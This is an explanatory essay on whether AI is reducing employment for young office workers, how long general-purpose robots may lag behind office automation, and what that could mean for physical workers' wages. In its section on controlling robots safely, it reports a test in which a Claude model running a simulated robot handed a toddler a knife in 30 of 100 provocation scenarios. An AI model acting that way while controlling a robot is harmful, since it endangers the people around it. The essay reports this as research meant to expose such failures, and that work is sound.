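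The age pattern fits the argument from recorded data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what new graduates bring, while senior staff rely on tacit knowledge. Catalini and colleagues fear this pattern because people who never do the routine work don't gain the experience needed to check it.

### Is AI the cause?

The indices used in this research mainly separate office work from physical work. At most 35% of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations, and only two of those occupations are suited to working from home. Anything that hurt young office workers after 2022 would therefore look like an effect of AI.

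Adjusting for education changes the estimate more than any other control does. Without this adjustment, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to 9 points, and in a slightly different sample it is 6 points and no longer statistically significant. Part of the unadjusted gap may reflect the pandemic, which disrupted young people's studies and may have left them less prepared. But AI may also be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could be anywhere between the unadjusted and adjusted estimates.

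Rising interest rates are the leading alternative to AI as an explanation for weaker employment in exposed occupations. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that workers in exposed occupations are normally 20% to 80% less likely than others to claim unemployment insurance. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, and in some quarters since then it has disappeared. After they account for the effect of interest rates on exposed jobs, the release of ChatGPT explains almost nothing more. In millions of LinkedIn profiles, they found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, a decline that also began before ChatGPT.

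Employers could have stopped hiring juniors early because they expected AI to improve. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that makes this less likely. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Construction is among the trades most sensitive to interest rates and least exposed to AI, so high rates alone should have hurt manual work more. Adjusting for each occupation's rate sensitivity changes their estimate by only a tenth of a point, although they measured that sensitivity from events before 2020 that mostly affected goods-producing industries. Frank and colleagues' unemployment data cover 22 broad groups of occupations, end in October 2025 and miss many new graduates, who often can't claim unemployment benefits.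 Interest rates are a good explanation for the trouble that began in 2022 but a poor one for the four points added since July 2025.

Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic is a less convincing explanation. Excluding computer occupations leaves the gap for young workers essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms narrows it only slightly. The pandemic did distort the comparison more generally, because exposed jobs held up better in 2020. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its earlier level and has since fallen about 30, so less than half of the fall is a return to that level.

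Past recessions are a bigger problem for the AI explanation. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied today's exposure scores to government employment records from 2001 and 2008, before today's language models existed. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in the rest. The table converts their results to percentages.

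| Change in employment | 2001 recession and after | 2008–09 recession and after | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra shortfall of young workers in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |

The last row compares the young workers' gap between the two kinds of industry with the older workers' gap. The difference between these gaps is nearly the same size in all three periods, so firms that stop recruiting can produce this pattern without AI. Unlike in the earlier periods, employment of older workers in exposed industries has held up, and no recession has occurred. Meng and Chen don't think their data can show whether AI is responsible.

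The size of the effect is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers in the ADP sample fell 13 points behind the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey, they fell about 2 points behind, and the margin of error included zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the whole country. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration. They call their findings descriptive.

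*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when Fairlie and Wu counted those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. They thought this might be the first summer when enough employers used AI for an effect to appear. But a graduate who hoped to write software and took a job in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment could stay steady even if there were fewer openings in exposed jobs.

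The best evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from comparisons within office work. Using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations in which users hand over whole tasks from those in which they work with the model. Young workers' employment fell about 10% for each standard step up in handing over tasks, but hardly changed with working alongside the model. Neither high interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that difference. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in a household survey, but their estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

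### Customer service, clerks and manual jobs

Customer service is a likely place for early job losses, because the work is mostly conversation and companies already record much of it. In the United States, young workers in these jobs have again done worst. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that the number of older customer service representatives has stayed fairly stable or grown.

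Freelance work changed even faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. It also cites a study that found a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine learning programming. This pattern doesn't follow verifier's law, since programming is easier to check than most writing. Customers may have cared less about checking a cheap article than about checking code, or AI may have created more programming work than it removed.

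Across all ages, though, office work is not shrinking. Total employment in the ADP sample grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that in July 2026 employment was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and 1.1% higher in the least exposed jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds no decline in payrolls in exposed industries through early 2026, except in computer systems design, where they are below their late-2022 peak. National studies in Denmark and the United States, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no clear link between AI and total employment. Payroll totals would look much the same now whether AI had no effect or was only beginning to have one.

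Clerical work's share of American employment fell gradually throughout the computing era, long before conversational AI. A new decline would be evidence of AI automation only if it were clearly faster than the old one.

Employment in the occupations least exposed to AI, which are mostly physical, has grown somewhat faster than in the most exposed ones, and the difference is largest among young workers. The argument predicts this pattern, whereas the 2013 forecast implied the opposite for construction workers and cooks. But the pattern tests only half of the prediction, because it doesn't show how far robotics lags behind office software. General-purpose robots still failed too often in 2026 for many employers to want them, so manual employment would have held up whether robots were two years behind or twenty.

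## How long physical work might lag, and what that would do to wages

Employment figures don't yet show how far robots lag behind office software, so estimates of the lag rest on forecasts. These range from almost nothing to several decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. A robot may be able to do a job years before it does the job reliably, and more years may pass before it costs less than a person.

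### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Douglas's 2025 estimate was about a decade, and people have been giving that answer for a long time. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects past predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. A Wall Street analyst quoted in *Time* in 1983 expected personal robots to need another ten years to find a real market. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think robots are coming this time, but these past predictions are a good reason to distrust any single date.

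The most optimistic forecasts come from people who sell robots or the chips inside them. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January that humanoid robots would match human ability this year. Elon Musk has said Tesla could sell its Optimus robot to the public by the end of 2027, for as little as $20,000. Huang's deadline has almost passed, and general-purpose robots still fail too often for most jobs. In January, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun said that no company building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

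Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, thinks robots are 20 to 30 years away from doing household chores (Shao, 2026, *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*). A robot maker has little reason to be pessimistic about robots, but Agility sells mainly to warehouses and factories, so it loses little by saying home robots are decades away. Hurst also calls the idea that more training data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed. That is hard to reconcile with this year's results, in which more data did improve robots, though slowly.

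Outsiders can't easily see for themselves how far robotics lags. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that people have no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try, and that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. On these forecasts, the lag would differ from task to task, with robots doing some simple physical work 13 years before AI could do the hardest remaining work of any kind.

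### When robots become cheaper than people

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can do about three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings such as a purpose-built assembly line. Robots cost less than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

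최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* ("Robots can do 74% of physical work, but only 0.3% more cheaply than people"), gives the assumed decline in robot prices as about 3% a year, which would make robots about 70% cheaper after 40 years. At 10% a year, prices would fall that far in less than 12 years.

Better software could have the same effect even if hardware prices don't fall. A robot that works 3.4 times as fast at the same hourly cost does each job for about 70% less. So the 40-year figure is a poor forecast if AI makes robots much faster or more reliable, though it shows how slowly hardware has become cheaper.

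Automating a job also means automating the work around its main task. A robot with a camera can weld, but 최 reports that automating the rest of a welder's job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

The range of tasks robots can do has grown slowly too. Anthropic estimates that each year's advances have brought about 2% of the remaining physical work within robots' reach. At that rate, halving the remaining quarter would take about 34 years.

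### If AI takes over AI research

All these rates come from a period when people did the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, from which they calculate that Anthropic is already progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI.

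In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasons that better learning methods spread from one field to others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and most recent robot models use it too.

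Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that, in a study he helped fund, better training data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and learned to generate more of it. Researchers could do the same for robots by discarding bad video and building simulations, but somebody still has to record most of the movement data that robots need.

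Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, thinks AI will stop needing so much data soon after it takes over AI research. If he is right, a robot might learn a new job from a few demonstrations, and the shortage of recordings would hardly matter. Erdil puts the chance of such runaway progress at only 10% to 20% over the next three years, because AI researchers would still have a fixed amount of computing and real data.

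How much any of this would shorten the lag depends on how much of the remaining work is research that a computer can do. Suppose Douglas's decade is six years of such research and four years of building and testing machines. If AI made the research 1.7 times as fast, the decade would shrink to about seven and a half years. Making the research ten times as fast would cut it to 4.6 years, and no research speedup could cut it below four. The division into six and four is a guess, and the 1.7 figure is for AI research at one company, not robotics.

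The lag between office automation and robots could grow even if robots arrive sooner. If AI research brought office automation forward from 2030 to 2027 and robots from 2040 to 2038, the lag would grow from 10 years to 11.

### What software can speed up

AI already does much of the programming in a robotics project. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't operate a commercial robot dog on its own because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. A team of people working without AI got stuck at the same step. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 has since done every task the human teams completed, without help and about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. They say this is far from solving robotics. Part of what had held people up was a digital task, which AI can now do.

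Simulators are another promising target for AI programmers. Engineers can compare a simulator's predictions with measurements of real cloth or real collisions, which gives the AI a score to improve. They only have to measure each material or movement once. AI could also design a new gripper on a computer and test thousands of variations, but a company would have to build the best ones to learn how quickly they wear out.

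Controlling a robot safely is harder than writing its software. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when given text descriptions of the situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But good judgement in office work evidently doesn't fully carry over to controlling a robot.

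### What software can't speed up

Even a perfect robot design still has to be manufactured. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) reports that Tesla has begun early production on a line designed to build a million Optimus robots a year. At full speed, the line would take less than three days to build as many full-size humanoids as were sold worldwide in 2025, which implies sales of about 8,000 that year.

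Physical tasks take up 46% of American working time, equivalent to about 74 million of 160 million workers. If one robot did as much as two and a half people because it worked longer hours, the country would need roughly 30 million robots to do this work. The Tesla line would take 30 years to build that many. If worldwide sales instead doubled every year from 8,000 in 2025, total sales would reach 30 million in 2036.

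That is close to Douglas's decade, and it assumes that robots are good enough to buy the whole time and that they all go to the United States. Doubling every year is very fast for a product made of motors, gearboxes, bearings and sensors, because each supplier has to expand its own factory. General-purpose humanoids may not be the quickest route to automating physical work. Travis Kalanick, whose company Atoms raised $1.7 billion this year, told investors that industrial work needs machines built for one job. Such machines can be simpler and more reliable, but each kind needs its own design and customers.

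Energy is probably a smaller obstacle for the robots than for the AI that runs them. If each robot used 500 watts on average, 30 million robots would need 15 gigawatts. Bricken mentioned a forecast in 2025 that the United States was already about 34 gigawatts short of the power it needed, and AI data centres would compete with robot factories for new supply. New power lines and factories need permits. Regulators can also withdraw permission for machines already in use, as California did with Waymo's cars on freeways.

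### People as the hands of AI

If AI masters office work while robots are still scarce, employers will have plenty of cheap planning and a shortage of physical labor. Bricken described to Patel a "really dystopian future" in which people wear earphones and smart glasses while an AI watches through cameras, tells them what to do and draws a box around the object they should pick up. Douglas added that AI systems wouldn't necessarily want this, and that it could happen simply because people's most valuable skill would be to "be amazing robots".

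Milder versions of AI directing people's physical work exist. Some warehouse workers already follow a headset's instructions about which shelf to visit next, although ordinary software can give those instructions. In biology, people carried out the experiments that FutureHouse's AI proposed, and outside laboratories made the proteins that Claude designed. These scientists were skilled, and nobody gave them moment-by-moment instructions.

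If an AI explained each step, a former bookkeeper might be able to replace a boiler's pump after a week of training instead of several years. Displaced office workers could then find physical work more quickly, but experienced plumbers would lose some of the extra pay their knowledge earns them.

### Would physical workers earn more?

Douglas called the years between office automation and good robots "a pretty terrible decade". People would have lost their jobs but would not yet have the new medicines and plentiful goods that depend on progress in biology and robotics. Patel replied that the average person might be better off, because physical workers would complement enormously valuable AI labour and their wages would rise.

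A small model shows when each of them would be right:

Output = √(D × P)

D is the amount of digital work and P the amount of physical work. Suppose 50 people do each kind, and each person supplies one unit. Output is then 50. In a competitive market, a physical worker earns what one more unit of physical work would add to output, which is:

Wage = ½ × √(D / P)

At the start, that is 0.5. If AI then takes over all the digital work and the 50 office workers move to physical jobs, P becomes 100. The result depends on how much digital work AI does.

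| | Digital work | Physical work | Output | Wage | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | |
| AI only replaces the office workers | 50 | 100 | 71 | 0.35 | −29% |
| AI doubles digital work | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | None |
| AI quadruples digital work | 200 | 100 | 141 | 0.71 | +41% |

Because physical work has doubled, digital work must also double for wages to return to their starting level. That favours Patel's view, since a developer can copy a capable model cheaply and run it day and night. But D, the amount of digital work, includes only useful work. A company that receives four times as many market reports hasn't quadrupled its digital output unless somebody can check them and act on them.

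The formula also lets digital work replace physical work quite easily. In the formula, quadrupling digital work doubles the output of 100 builders, but four times as many architects' drawings wouldn't let them build twice as many houses. If every unit of output instead needed one unit of each kind of work, 100 physical workers could produce at most 100 units, however good AI became. This is Douglas's world without material abundance, but physical workers' pay would double, because digital work would be so plentiful that it cost almost nothing and they would receive nearly all the output. If AI did only the 50 units of digital work it took over, half the physical workers would have nothing to do, and competition for jobs would push wages towards zero.

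Both versions assume that every office worker finds a physical job, which may be their least realistic assumption. A 58-year-old accountant can't easily become a roofer, even with an AI giving instructions. Suppose only 25 of the 50 office workers move and AI doubles digital work. Under the original formula, physical workers earn 15% more, but average pay across all 100 people falls by 13% because 25 of them earn nothing. In that case, Patel would be right about physical workers, and Douglas would be right about many of the displaced office workers.

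In the original formula, workers' share of output also falls from 100% to 50% once AI does the digital work, and the other half goes to whoever owns the AI. Douglas wants governments to spread those gains and to keep people who already own shares or land from pulling permanently ahead. Patel worries that taxing AI's earnings would work only if today's legal and financial institutions survive the change.

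The model leaves out robots as well. If AI has quadrupled digital work and robots then add 100 units of physical work, raising P to 200, wages return to where they started. Another 200 units would leave wages 29% below their starting level. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots. A short lag would bring cheap goods sooner but give physical workers less time to benefit from higher pay. A former accountant who had spent three years learning a trade might finish just as the robots arrived.
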